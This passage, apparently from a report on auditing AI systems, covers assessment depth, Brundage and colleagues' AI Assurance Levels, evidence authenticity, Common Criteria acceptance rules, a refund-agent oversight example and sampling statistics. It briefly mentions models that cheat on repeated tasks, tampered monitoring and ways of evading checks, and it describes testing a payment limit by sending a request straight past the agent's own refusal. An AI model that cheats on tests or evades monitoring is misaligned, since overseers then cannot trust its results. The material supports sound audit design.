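*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the method to companies that hold sensitive US government information. Canada has used its own version since April 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (2026).

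One requirement concerns privileged accounts, which give administrators more power over a system than ordinary users have. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether only those people hold them, and whether they must use ordinary accounts for work unrelated to security.

Suppose the recruitment firm allows five engineers to hold privileged accounts on the servers that run its ranking software. The table shows what an assessor might do at each level.

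| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Review the access policy and compare the five names with the list of privileged accounts | Also study how the firm grants and removes these accounts, and inspect the settings on the servers | Also analyse a year of audit records for temporary privileges and for administrators doing ordinary work |
| Interview | Ask an administrator and the security manager general questions | Also ask in detail about weak points, such as emergency access | Also ask probing questions about exceptions, and speak to more people |
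| Test | Log in with an ordinary account and try an administrator's action | Use the system design to try other routes, such as the deployment tool | Use source code and detailed designs to look for every route to higher privileges, and try each one |
| Coverage | Representative sample of accounts and servers | Also the servers that hold applicants' data | Larger sample, enough to judge whether the control works consistently |

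Suppose that the deployment tool has its own privileged account and that any of the firm's 30 developers can edit its scripts, so the firm in effect has 30 administrators. A basic assessor could easily pass the firm, because the five names match and the tool's account looks routine. A focused assessor knows that the tool exists and has a reason to ask who controls it. A comprehensive assessor would read the scripts and could prove the problem by using one to perform an administrator's action.

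The basic assessor followed the method correctly but still reached the wrong verdict. A verdict on this control therefore means little unless the reader also knows the depth and coverage of the assessment.

A failed attempt to break into a system is weaker evidence than a successful one. NIST describes penetration testing, in which assessors imitate an attacker, as a way to find weaknesses and estimate how much effort an attacker would need, not as a way to verify security. The result depends on the testers, the date and the agreed rules.

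Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or objects. They use only two results, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second can mean either that something may be wrong or that the assessor could not get enough information, so people who see only the result cannot tell whether the firm has a faulty control or a missing log.

### How access limits the conclusion

An assessor can choose comprehensive depth only if the auditee grants access to its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that link the conclusions an auditor may draw to the access the auditor has. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

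| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of the model; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
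| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

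The two later dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels.

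The wording of a conclusion should match the assurance level. In the example given for AAL-1, an auditor reports that it queried the model for three weeks and found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could state that it reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The AAL-1 statement covers only what one team found by querying the model, but it could easily be shortened in a press release to "auditors found the model safe".

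The published accounts of the White House accord do not mention a level, but its auditors would seem to need at least AAL-2, which takes months, to conclude that a company's internal controls work. An AAL-1 auditor can find basic failures in those controls but cannot reliably detect that staff ignore the written procedures.

One weakness of the scheme is that each level combines several factors, including access, duration, methods and the auditor's independence. If a team gets full access to a model's internals for only two weeks, it is not obvious which level applies. Reporting each factor separately along with the level would be safer. Several authors also work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could profit from deeper audits. But the limits they describe at the lower levels still hold, since nobody can rule out a hidden training run by querying one model.

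Companies have good reason to restrict access, because model weights and security documents are valuable to thieves and competitors. Possible compromises include work on the company's premises, monitored laptops, and secure environments that hide the weights from the auditor and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in production.

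If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences. Financial auditing has a similar rule. Under ISA 500, management's refusal to provide a requested statement is itself evidence, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence elsewhere may have to report a limitation on the scope of the audit. An AI assessor who cannot see the logs should at least withhold a pass. It is harder to decide whether to record a failure, because an honest company with a cautious legal department would also refuse access.

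### Is the evidence genuine?

The assessor also has to know that a log, model version or report is what it appears to be. Under AS 1105, auditors do not have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must act when something suggests that a document is not genuine or has been altered without their knowledge. The IAASB draft would remove wording about accepting records as genuine from a related standard, ISA 200, although auditors still would not need to consider the authenticity of every document. Presuming that records are genuine is riskier in an AI audit, because most of the evidence consists of files that the auditee's engineers may be able to rewrite without leaving a visible trace.

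In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the entry's contents, and changing one character changes the code. If someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint, so the assessor or another outsider needs to hold a recent one that the company cannot change. A match with that fingerprint shows only that nobody has altered the earlier entries since the outsider received it. The original entries could be false, or the system might never have recorded the important events.

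**Model versions.** The model the auditor tests may not be the one customers use. If the auditor can reach the weights, comparing fingerprints of the two files shows whether they are identical. Otherwise, the auditor can send the same inputs to both models many times and compare the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures in AAL-2. These signatures are weaker evidence than fingerprints because a small change in training may not affect the answers to the chosen inputs. For AAL-3, they propose cryptographic records of how the company trained the model. AAL-4 would add hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running.

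When the auditee supplies a security firm's report as a PDF, the simplest check is to ask the firm for its own copy. If a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, AS 1105 now requires the auditor to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed the information or the controls over it. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). Even a genuine report can mislead if it covers last year's model.

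### Questions for any item of evidence

An assessor can ask these questions about any item, in roughly this order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the rest pointless.

1. Which requirement does it concern, and would it look different if the auditee failed that requirement? If not, set it aside.
2. Is it genuine? Find out who could have changed it, and get it from the original source if possible.
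3. Does it cover the right version, configuration and period?
4. Who produced it, how do they know, and what would a different result have cost them?
5. Who selected it, and from what? Ask for the complete list and check that nothing is missing.
6. Does any other evidence contradict it? Resolve the conflict before giving a verdict.
7. What must the assessor still take on trust because of limited access? Record this next to the verdict.
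8. Together with the other evidence, is it enough, given the harm that a wrong pass would do? If not, look for a different kind of evidence before collecting more of the same.

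## How an acceptance rule is written

Auditing standards leave assessors to judge when they have enough evidence. An acceptance rule is meant to settle what counts as enough before anyone has seen a particular auditee's files. IT security evaluators have a template for writing such rules, and most of it would work for AI systems too.

### The fields in Common Criteria

Common Criteria, the international regime for IT security evaluation, covers products as different as smart cards and network devices. Its general methodology has to fit all of them, so its instructions are broad. Practitioners began writing narrower instructions for single technologies, and Part 4 of Common Criteria (2022) later gave them a common format for "objective, repeatable and reproducible" methods. Each narrower instruction is called an **evaluation activity** and is the regime's nearest equivalent to an acceptance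 rule. Part 4 specifies the fields an author has to fill in but contains no activities itself.

| Field | Status | What the author writes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mandatory | What the activity should establish, and how far an evaluator may adapt it to an unusual product |
| Inputs | Mandatory | What the developer must hand over |
| Tools | Optional | Enough detail for another evaluator to obtain or rebuild the same type of tool |
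| Evaluator competence | Optional | The knowledge or skills that the work needs |
| Assessment strategy | Mandatory | The steps, the expected outcome of each, and what to do if a step goes wrong |
| Pass/fail criteria | Optional | The observations that lead to each verdict |
| Reporting | Optional | What the evaluator must write down |
| Rationale | Mandatory | Why the activity is a fair version of the general methodology and leaves nothing out |

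Pass/fail criteria are optional. Because products implement the same function in different ways, an author can leave the criteria out and rely on the general methodology, or tie them loosely to the objective. An author who sets separate criteria must make them as consistent as possible across evaluations. Common Criteria gives "the TOE deletes the data" as a poor criterion (the TOE, or target of evaluation, is the product under test), because the evaluator can't tell how to establish the deletion. A better criterion is that the product returns a "file not found" error.

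The better criterion is weaker in one respect, because many systems return that error while the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. If the requirement was meant to protect data on a stolen laptop, every evaluator would see the same error and wrongly pass the product. An author who wants verdicts to be correct as well as reproducible could require the evaluator to read the disk directly with a specified type of tool, though that costs more and needs a more skilled evaluator.

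The assessment strategy matters most when a step doesn't produce the expected outcome. The author must specify whether the evaluator then goes back and tries a different input, stops and records the result, or carries on. Otherwise one evaluator will give up after the first failed connection while another keeps trying until it works.

A strategy can also settle choices that seem subjective. Evaluators have to search public sources for known weaknesses in a product, and the general instruction lets them choose the sources and search terms. In one of Part 4's examples, the activity specifies the sources, and perhaps the searches, and sets criteria for which results to analyse and test.

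If the published requirements for a type of product include these activities, the developer's own security specification may not add to, change or remove them, and evaluators must carry them out and report on them.

### "Check" and "examine"

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the companion to Part 4, defines two verbs for reaching a verdict. To **check** is to reach it by a simple comparison, which takes no expertise, while to **examine** is to reach it by expert analysis. For example, an evaluator checks that the version number on a product matches the one in its manual, but has to examine the manual to decide whether an administrator who follows it would end up with a secure product.

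The verbs show roughly where verdicts will vary. If a standard contains fifty checks and ten examinations, two assessors will probably disagree mostly on the examinations, so the scheme owner should spend its training budget on those. It could also try to turn some of them into checks.

A rule that says "check" can still require judgement. "Check that the incident log is complete" is a comparison only if the rule names a second list to compare the log with. Common Criteria lets authors add their own verbs only if each verb's definition makes clear how much judgement it involves. Its example is "cover", which an author could use to mean trying every defined and undefined value that fits in a field. With that definition, an instruction to cover the payment-mode field means the same thing to every evaluator.

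When a criterion needs judgement, the evaluator must record the specific factors behind the conclusion. A second evaluator who disagrees can then tell whether the two of them saw different facts or weighed the same facts differently.

Under the methodology, every verdict starts as "inconclusive", and drafts cannot support any verdict. Evidence leads to a fail if the evaluator cannot fully understand it or if it obviously contradicts itself or other evidence. A contradiction is "obvious" if the evaluator comes across it during the work, and evaluators have no duty to search everything for one. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts because only one noticed that page 12 of one document conflicts with page 80 of another.

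Small wording problems persist even after several versions of a standard. Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long. One correction requires user guidance to describe functions that "shall" be controlled, rather than those that "should be controlled". Another concerns a requirement for a "consistency rationale" that did not specify what the rationale had to cover.

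### Splitting a requirement

Many requirements contain several questions, and an assessor who gives one verdict on all of them has to decide privately how much each counts. Ross and Pillitteri avoid this by splitting each requirement into **determination statements**, which the assessor judges one at a time. The three questions about privileged accounts in the previous section come from such statements. Each statement has a reference number that links its finding to the requirement.

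The requirement restricts privileged accounts to certain people but leaves a blank for who they are. NIST calls this blank an *organisation-defined parameter*. The assessor determines whether the organisation has filled it in, and then whether practice matches what it specified. Account management alone has six such blanks, including how long an account may go unused before it must be disabled.

Leaving some values blank for each organisation to fill in lets the same standard apply to very different organisations. But an organisation that allows ten years of disuse meets the requirement to define a period just as fully as one that allows thirty days. If buyers will compare a scheme's certificates, the scheme should therefore set the most important values itself, or at least limit their range.

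NIST is less strict about evidence, which assessors choose from a list of suggestions. Two assessors could therefore answer the same precise question using evidence of quite different quality. For example, to find out who holds privileged accounts, one might read a list of administrators while the other reads the server settings.

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI systems, wants criteria that an auditor can mark only as compliant or non-compliant. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) assigns each criterion a type of evidence: a contract, correspondence, an internal log or database, a procedure manual, a public document, or physical testing. The auditor may use another type only to get more assurance. A high-level policy is not enough to show that a company has implemented something.

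The yes-or-no question is often whether a record exists. A company must comply with a "shall" criterion, but it can satisfy a "should" criterion by documenting why it accepted the risk of not complying. For a "may" criterion, it documents its choice with the pros and cons. Two auditors will probably agree on whether such a document exists, but they may disagree about whether its reasons are good. The manual also requires companies to present trade-offs to decision-makers "in an unbiased manner", so auditors must use judgement to answer yes or no. ForHumanity's library of templates and thresholds helps auditors with such questions, but it is not binding.

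The criteria also refer to "relevant legal frameworks" instead of named statutes, partly so that they do not become "brittle" and break whenever a law changes. However, someone then has to work out which laws apply.

### A refund agent with a $500 limit

Suppose a retailer's AI customer service agent can pay refunds, and a standard requires "effective human oversight" of those refunds. Under that wording, one assessor could pass the retailer because a manager reads a weekly report, while another could fail it because nobody approves individual payments.

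To write a better rule, the author can start by listing the ways oversight could fail. There might be no decision about which refunds need a person's approval, or the software might not enforce that decision. Staff might approve refunds after the money has gone, or approve whatever appears on the screen. There might be no one who can stop the agent if it starts paying out wildly. The author can then turn each failure into a statement.

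The scheme sets the limit at $500 per order, so the retailer cannot raise it to $50,000. The limit applies to the total refunded on an order, because the agent could otherwise pay $600 as two refunds of $300.

| Statement | Artefact | Procedure | Threshold for a pass | Missing or conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The retailer has adopted the limit | Refund procedure in force during the audit period | Check the text | A named role must approve, before payment, any refund that takes an order above $500 | No procedure: fail. Two versions in force: judge the laxer one |
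| 2. The software enforces the limit | Payment settings and the log of the assessor's own attempts | Test refunds on both sides of the limit | The payment service holds every refund above the limit | Test copy differs from the live system: inconclusive. Agent's account conflicts with the payment log: use the log |
| 3. Staff approved large refunds in time | Payment provider's list of the year's refunds, and the retailer's approval log | Check every order above $500 against the approval log | No exceptions: each has an earlier approval by someone in the named role | No approval record: fail. No list from the provider: inconclusive. Times conflict and no third record settles it: inconclusive |
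| 4. Reviewers catch bad refunds | Reviewers' decisions on 40 requests that the assessor places in their queue | Test with 20 bad and 20 good requests | Reviewers reject at least 18 bad requests and approve at least 18 good ones | Reviewers recognise the test, or decide fewer than 40 requests: inconclusive, then repeat |
| 5. Staff can stop the agent's refunds | Payment log from an unannounced drill | Test at a time the assessor picks | No refund goes out more than five minutes after the assessor's request | Nobody on duty may stop refunds: fail. Screen shows "stopped" but the log shows payments: fail |

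Each statement gets a pass, a fail or "inconclusive". It fails if the evidence is complete and consistent and the result misses the threshold. The numbers in statements 4 and 5 are only illustrations, and a real scheme would have to justify them.

Statements 1 and 3 are checks, so two assessors should nearly always agree on them. Statement 2 needs more care. Written out in the Common Criteria fields, it might look like this:

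- **Objective:** establish that the agent cannot pay a refund above the limit without approval, whatever a customer writes to it.
- **Inputs:** the live payment settings, a test copy of the agent and the payment service, and a set of paid test orders.
- **Tools:** a program that can send requests straight to the payment service with the agent's credentials.
- **Competence:** the ability to read the payment service's technical documentation and write such requests.
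- **Strategy:**
  1. Compare the settings of the test copy with the live ones. If they differ, stop and record "inconclusive".
  2. Ask the agent to refund $500.00, $500.01 and $5,000 on three separate orders, and $300 twice on a fourth.
  3. If the agent declines any of these, send the same request directly to the payment service.
  4. Read the payment log.
- **Pass/fail criteria:** pass if the service paid the $500.00 and the first $300 and held the other three refunds for approval. Fail if it paid any of those three without approval. If it held all five, record "inconclusive", because the service may simply be broken.
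- **Reporting:** the versions of both systems, every request, and the full log.
- **Rationale:** the test covers the limit itself, a split refund and a request that gets past the agent's own caution. It assumes that the agent cannot give money back in another way, such as by issuing vouchers, and the assessor must confirm this.

Step 3 is easy to forget. The model may refuse a suspicious $5,000 refund on its own, and then the request never reaches the payment service and the assessor doesn't learn whether the limit works. The model might not refuse after its next update, or with a more persuasive customer.

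Statement 4 covers most of what "effective" means. A reviewer who approves 300 refunds an hour without reading them can still satisfy statement 3. The bad test requests should break the retailer's own refund policy in a way the reviewer can see on the screen, such as asking for a refund on an item the customer never bought. Before the test, two people should independently sort the requests into good and bad and drop any they disagree on, so that no reviewer fails over a request with no clear answer. The test includes good requests because reviewers could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

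The rule also has to cover empty cases. If no order went above $500 all year, statement 3 is true but gives no evidence that approvals work. It can still count as a pass here because statements 2 and 4 test the process directly. Without them, "inconclusive" would be safer.

The last column of the table follows the principle that the retailer should not gain by losing a record it has to keep. A skipped approval leaves the same gap in the log as an unrecorded one, so if gaps led to "inconclusive", no retailer could fail for skipping approvals altogether. The network-isolation rule in the first section has this weakness, because a company that found a forbidden connection could delete enough logs to turn a fail into "inconclusive". How much that would help the company depends on how the scheme combines verdicts. "Inconclusive" is fairer when the gap is someone else's fault, for example if the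 payment provider refuses to supply its list.

### Turning scored evidence into a calculation

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) leaves even less to the assessor. A person still scores the evidence, but a program works out everything that follows. The framework assesses the security risk of AI software and does not certify anything.

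Each of the 62 controls comes with a place to look for evidence and a four-level rubric. For vulnerability scanning, a project scores 0 if it never scans, 1 if it scans ad hoc, 2 if it scans on a schedule, and 3 if the scheduled scans can also block new code. If the named artefact is missing, the score is 0.

The program then uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and defences against them. Some controls are mandatory for a defence, while others can stand in for each other. The strength of a defence is

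min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control).

For example, if the mandatory controls score 3 and 2 and the alternatives score 0 and 1, the defence has a strength of 1. The program uses these strengths to rate how feasible each attack technique is, also from 0 to 3. If a core defence against a technique has a strength of 0, the technique gets the worst rating, 3.

A fixed, signed version of the assessment policy contains all the choices behind this calculation, including the rubrics, the edition of ATLAS and the list of controls that count towards each defence. Every report includes a cryptographic fingerprint of that version, so anyone with the same policy and scores can reproduce the result. Ordinary audit schemes could do the same with little effort. Their certificates usually name the edition of the standard, but guidance to assessors can change between editions.

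Huang and colleagues also checked the logic formally. For every possible combination of scores, a solver searched for violations of four properties:

- All results stay between 0 and 3.
- Every combination of scores produces a result.
- The program applies its rules in the right order.
- A higher score for a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

The solver ran 302 checks and found no violation. The last property matters to auditees because, without it, improving a project's security could worsen its rating. The checks don't show that the policy links the right controls to the right defences or that the scores are correct.

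The scores were less stable than the program. Huang and colleagues argue that the content of the artefacts determines the scores, not the assessor's discretion. To test the rubric, a second assessor rescored 15 controls for each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, which developers use to run AI models. Both assessors worked from the same list of permitted files. They gave the same score on 18 of the 30 control instances (60.0%), differed by one level on 11, and differed by two levels on one.

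The published scores show that the agreement is weaker than it looks. In nine of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0. In the 21 instances where at least one of them found something, they agreed on only nine.

Such differences seem likely to affect the final ratings more than Huang and colleagues expect. They expect little effect because nearly all the differences are within one level. But in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, and a 0 can be enough to give an attack the worst rating. The paper's baseline results use the first assessor's scores in all 30 instances, so running the program on the second assessor's scores would show how much the ratings change.

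### Why the assessors disagreed

The assessors disagreed mostly where a project described a practice in prose but had no dedicated artefact for it. For version pinning, which fixes the exact version of each software component, the permitted evidence is dependency files. These files either fix the versions or don't, and the assessors agreed on both projects. For incident response, the evidence is documents such as a project's security page. A draft plan scores 1 and a plan that people have been trained on scores 2, and the assessors split between 1 and 2 on both projects. A web page that describes training doesn't show that anyone attended, so each assessor had to decide how much credit to give the description.

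The two assessors' scores differed most on vulnerability scanning, where the first gave KServe a 0 and the second gave it a 2. Huang and colleagues point out that documentation can describe scanning without any automated step that enforces it. An assessor who credits the stated intention will judge the same page differently from one who looks for enforcement.

The pattern has exceptions. The assessors agreed on performance monitoring in both projects, although the evidence for it is also mostly prose. With only two assessors and two projects, one person's habits could explain much of the result.

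Still, Huang and colleagues suggest a sensible remedy, which is to name more artefacts. Level 2 for incident response could require a dated attendance record from a training session. A project with a good plan but no such record would then get a 1 from both assessors. For the same reason, the refund rule relies on payment logs and reviewers' decisions, and uses the written procedure only for statement 1.

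### The case against precise rules

Critics of precise rules object that a company that knows exactly what the assessor will look for can produce that and nothing more. In their own experiment, Huang and colleagues raised the vulnerability-scanning score of a copy of KServe from 0 to 3 just by adding a file that sets up automated code scanning. Their scanning was real, but whether a failed scan blocks new code usually depends on settings outside that file, so another project could add the file and ignore the results.

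Such a trick would gain little in this framework. The scanning file and a second file, which generates a list of software components, together changed the rating of one attack technique out of 54. The trick would fully satisfy a pass/fail criterion that required only the scanning file.

Precise rules also work only for the kinds of product their author had in mind. Common Criteria acknowledges a trade-off between reproducible results and meaningful ones, and advises authors to give evaluators more discretion when developers can implement a function in many ways. The refund test works for an agent that pays through a payment service. If the agent issues vouchers instead, the test can run without error and still miss those refunds.

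More seriously, a set of good rules can fail to test what the requirement is meant to ensure. The retailer could satisfy all five statements even if its agent paid a thousand fraudulent refunds of $499 in one night with nobody watching. An assessor free to judge "effective human oversight" might well have asked about small refunds, but one working through the five statements might not, or might notice the problem and have nowhere to record it.

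Defenders can reply that vague rules are even easier to exploit. Under the original wording, the retailer can simply choose an assessor who accepts the weekly report, and it doesn't have to forge or stage anything. Everyone can also see a gap in a written rule, unlike a gap in one assessor's private idea of oversight, so the scheme owner can close it. In this case, the owner could add a sixth statement requiring the payment service to pause refunds once the daily total passes a set amount.

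Authors can make rules harder to game by testing what people and systems do rather than what the company has written down. They can also publish the procedure but keep the cases secret. The retailer may know that 40 test requests will arrive during the year, but not when, or what will be wrong with them. The easiest way to pass is then probably to employ reviewers who read the requests.

Fixed tests can miss problems nobody thought of, so a scheme could give the assessor two days afterwards to look for failures of oversight that no statement covers. This would bring back judgement, and two assessors would often find different things. Letting their findings block a certificate would make the outcome less reproducible, but otherwise the scheme would certify retailers despite failures its own assessor had found. Blocking still seems better for serious findings, provided that the assessor records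 the factors behind the decision so that a colleague can challenge it.

Stricter rules aren't necessarily more precise, and making rules stricter doesn't solve these problems. When Huang and colleagues tried a version of their policy in which no control could stand in for another, all five of the projects they assessed got the worst rating on all 54 techniques. Setting eight controls (seven for one project) to the top score didn't change any of the ratings. Assessors would agree perfectly under such a rule, but a buyer would learn nothing from the ratings. Huang and colleagues recommend trying a policy on a few typical projects first and loosening it if, for example, more than 90% of techniques get the worst rating in most of those projects. A scheme owner could use the same trial to see where two assessors disagree.

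Even a rule that passes a trial will need corrections, and the scheme owner has to make them. If an assessor quietly corrects a bad rule for one client, that client's verdict can't be compared with everyone else's. ForHumanity lets auditors and auditees appeal to its executive team if they think a criterion should be amended or suspended. ForHumanity may apply the outcome to all audits until the formal update, and an appeal stays in effect for one year unless ForHumanity extends it.

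## How many records or test runs are enough

An acceptance rule usually includes numbers, such as how many records the assessor checks and how many may fail. Whoever writes the rule can calculate these numbers after choosing the highest acceptable failure rate and an acceptable chance of passing a company that exceeds it.

### The zero-failure rule

In the simplest plan, the assessor draws *n* records at random and passes the company only if all of them are clean. If a share *p* of all records are faulty, each draw is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A scheme that wants confidence *C* needs this probability to be no higher than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

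n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean draws for 95% confidence | Clean draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, 3/*p* is a good approximation.

Auditors who check a company's controls often test 25 items. By the same formula, if all 25 pass, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 11%, at 95% confidence. If a company skips a required test for one release in twenty, a sample of 25 releases would include none of the failures 28% of the time.

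The 95% means that a company at or above the tolerated failure rate passes at most one time in twenty, not that a company that passed has a 95% chance of being below that rate. Suppose 100 companies apply, 90 with a failure rate of 5% and ten with no failures. With 59 draws, about four of the 90 pass along with all ten of the others, so roughly 30% of the certificates go to companies with a 5% failure rate.

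The formula also assumes that the sample is small compared with the full set of records. The recruitment firm had only 22 releases, and its auditor sampled eight. If two of the 22 had no test record, a random sample of eight would miss both 39% of the time. To be 95% confident that no more than one record is missing, the auditor would need to sample 17 releases, so they might as well check all 22.

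The rarer the harm, the more test runs are needed to show that its rate is tolerably low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to test for a harm rate of 1%. But even 100,000 prompts may be too few for rarer harms. If the suspected rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding no harm in any of those prompts is not enough to halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

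### Why two careful assessors get different verdicts

The 59-draw rule is precise, but two assessors can apply it correctly and still reach different verdicts on the same company. Suppose the company's true failure rate is 1%, well within the tolerated 5%. It passes with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. If two assessors each draw their own sample, the chance that one passes the company and the other fails it is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 49%.

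The rule limits only one of the two possible errors. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from a joint committee of measurement organisations that is better known as JCGM 106, names both. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting something that does not conform, and the *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting something that does. Controlling both takes a larger sample and some tolerance for failures. The scheme has to choose a bad rate that should nearly always fail and a good rate that should nearly always pass. With 5% and 1%, the options are:

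| Draws | Failures allowed | Company at 5% passes | Company at 1% passes | Two assessors disagree about the company at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% | 49% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% | 36% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% | 22% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% | 13% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% | 7% |

The last plan is the smallest that keeps both errors below 5%. It needs three times as many draws as the first and cuts disagreement about the good company from 49% to 7%.

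Companies between the two rates remain a problem. At a true rate of about 2.6%, a company has an even chance of passing the 181-draw plan, so two assessors disagree half the time. The 59-draw plan does better there, with 34% disagreement, because it fails most such companies. Every plan has a rate at which passing and failing are equally likely. A scheme can only move that rate away from those it expects companies to have, or require more draws to narrow the range around it in which assessors often disagree.

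Allowing four failures also makes sense only if a single failure is tolerable. Four missing signatures in 181 files may be acceptable, but a scheme should allow no escapes from an isolated test environment, even though a limit of zero will sometimes fail a good company.

### Guard bands

The same problem arises when an assessor measures something and compares the result with a limit. In the earlier example of a test, a model refused 973 of 1,000 harmful requests, so it failed on 2.7% of them. Suppose the limit is 3%. If the requests are independent random draws, the standard uncertainty of the measured rate is

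√(0.027 × 0.973 / 1,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

Laboratories usually double this to get the *expanded uncertainty*, U, which here is about 1 percentage point, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 3.7%.

Under *simple acceptance*, the model passes because 2.7% is below 3%. But its true rate has roughly a 28% chance of being above the limit, assuming a normal distribution and no other information about the model. That chance approaches 50% as the measured rate approaches the limit. The rule is also called "shared risk", because someone whose result falls just outside the limit has a similar chance of being wrongly rejected.

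A **guard band** makes passing harder. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, defines its width as

w = TL − AL,

where TL is the limit in the requirement (the tolerance limit) and AL is the limit that the measured value has to meet (the acceptance limit). With *w* = U, the acceptance limit drops from 3% to about 2%, or 20 failures in 1,000, and the model no longer passes. The risk of a false acceptance is then at most about 2.3%. A narrower band of 0.83 U keeps it below 5%.

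The cost falls on models that do meet the requirement:

| True failure rate | Passes under simple acceptance (at most 30 failures) | Passes with the guard band (at most 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, within the limit | 87% | 18% |
| 3.5%, over the limit | 22% | under 1% |

The guard band nearly eliminates wrong passes but fails most models whose true rate is 2.5%. Only a better measurement reduces both wrong passes and wrong failures at once. Four times as many requests would halve the uncertainty and therefore the guard band.

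A guard band can also protect the party under test. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads at least 107 km/h. By the same reasoning, a regulator that wants to fine an AI developer might require a result well over the limit, while a certifier requires one well under it. A model can therefore fail certification without having broken the limit. ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes, in which "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" cover the band on either side of the limit. This rule identifies borderline cases more clearly, though a company would probably advertise a conditional pass as a pass.

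Laboratories have to agree the decision rule with the customer before they measure anything, unless the standard already contains one. ILAC assumes that whoever receives the statement of conformity also bears the risk that it is wrong. This assumption holds for a factory that sends in its own gauges for calibration. In an AI audit, the developer is the customer but the public bears much of the risk. The scheme should therefore set the rule, so that the developer doesn't choose how much doubt other people have to accept.

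### Why repeated runs are worth less than they seem

All these calculations assume independent draws. Test runs of AI models often aren't independent. A model that cheats on a task once is likely to cheat when it gets the same task again, so the second run adds little information.

Suppose a test has *k* scenarios with *m* runs each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of the average score into two parts. In simplified notation, it is

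(B + W/m) / k,

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs shrink only W/m. More scenarios shrink everything.

The share B / (B + W) is the *intraclass correlation*, *r*. It is 0 if the scenarios are all alike and 1 if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. Compared with the same number of independent runs, the variance is larger by a factor of

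1 + (m − 1)r,

which is the **design effect**. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for tests of code editing.

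The correlation varies a lot between tests. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the stored notes of AI agents, measured a correlation of only 0.077 in 360 runs on 36 facts. With ten runs per fact, even this low correlation gives a design effect of 1.69, which raises the number of runs needed in each group for a comparison from 97 to 164. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a much stronger effect in a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so nine such questions gave about as much information as one independent question.

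### The 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker

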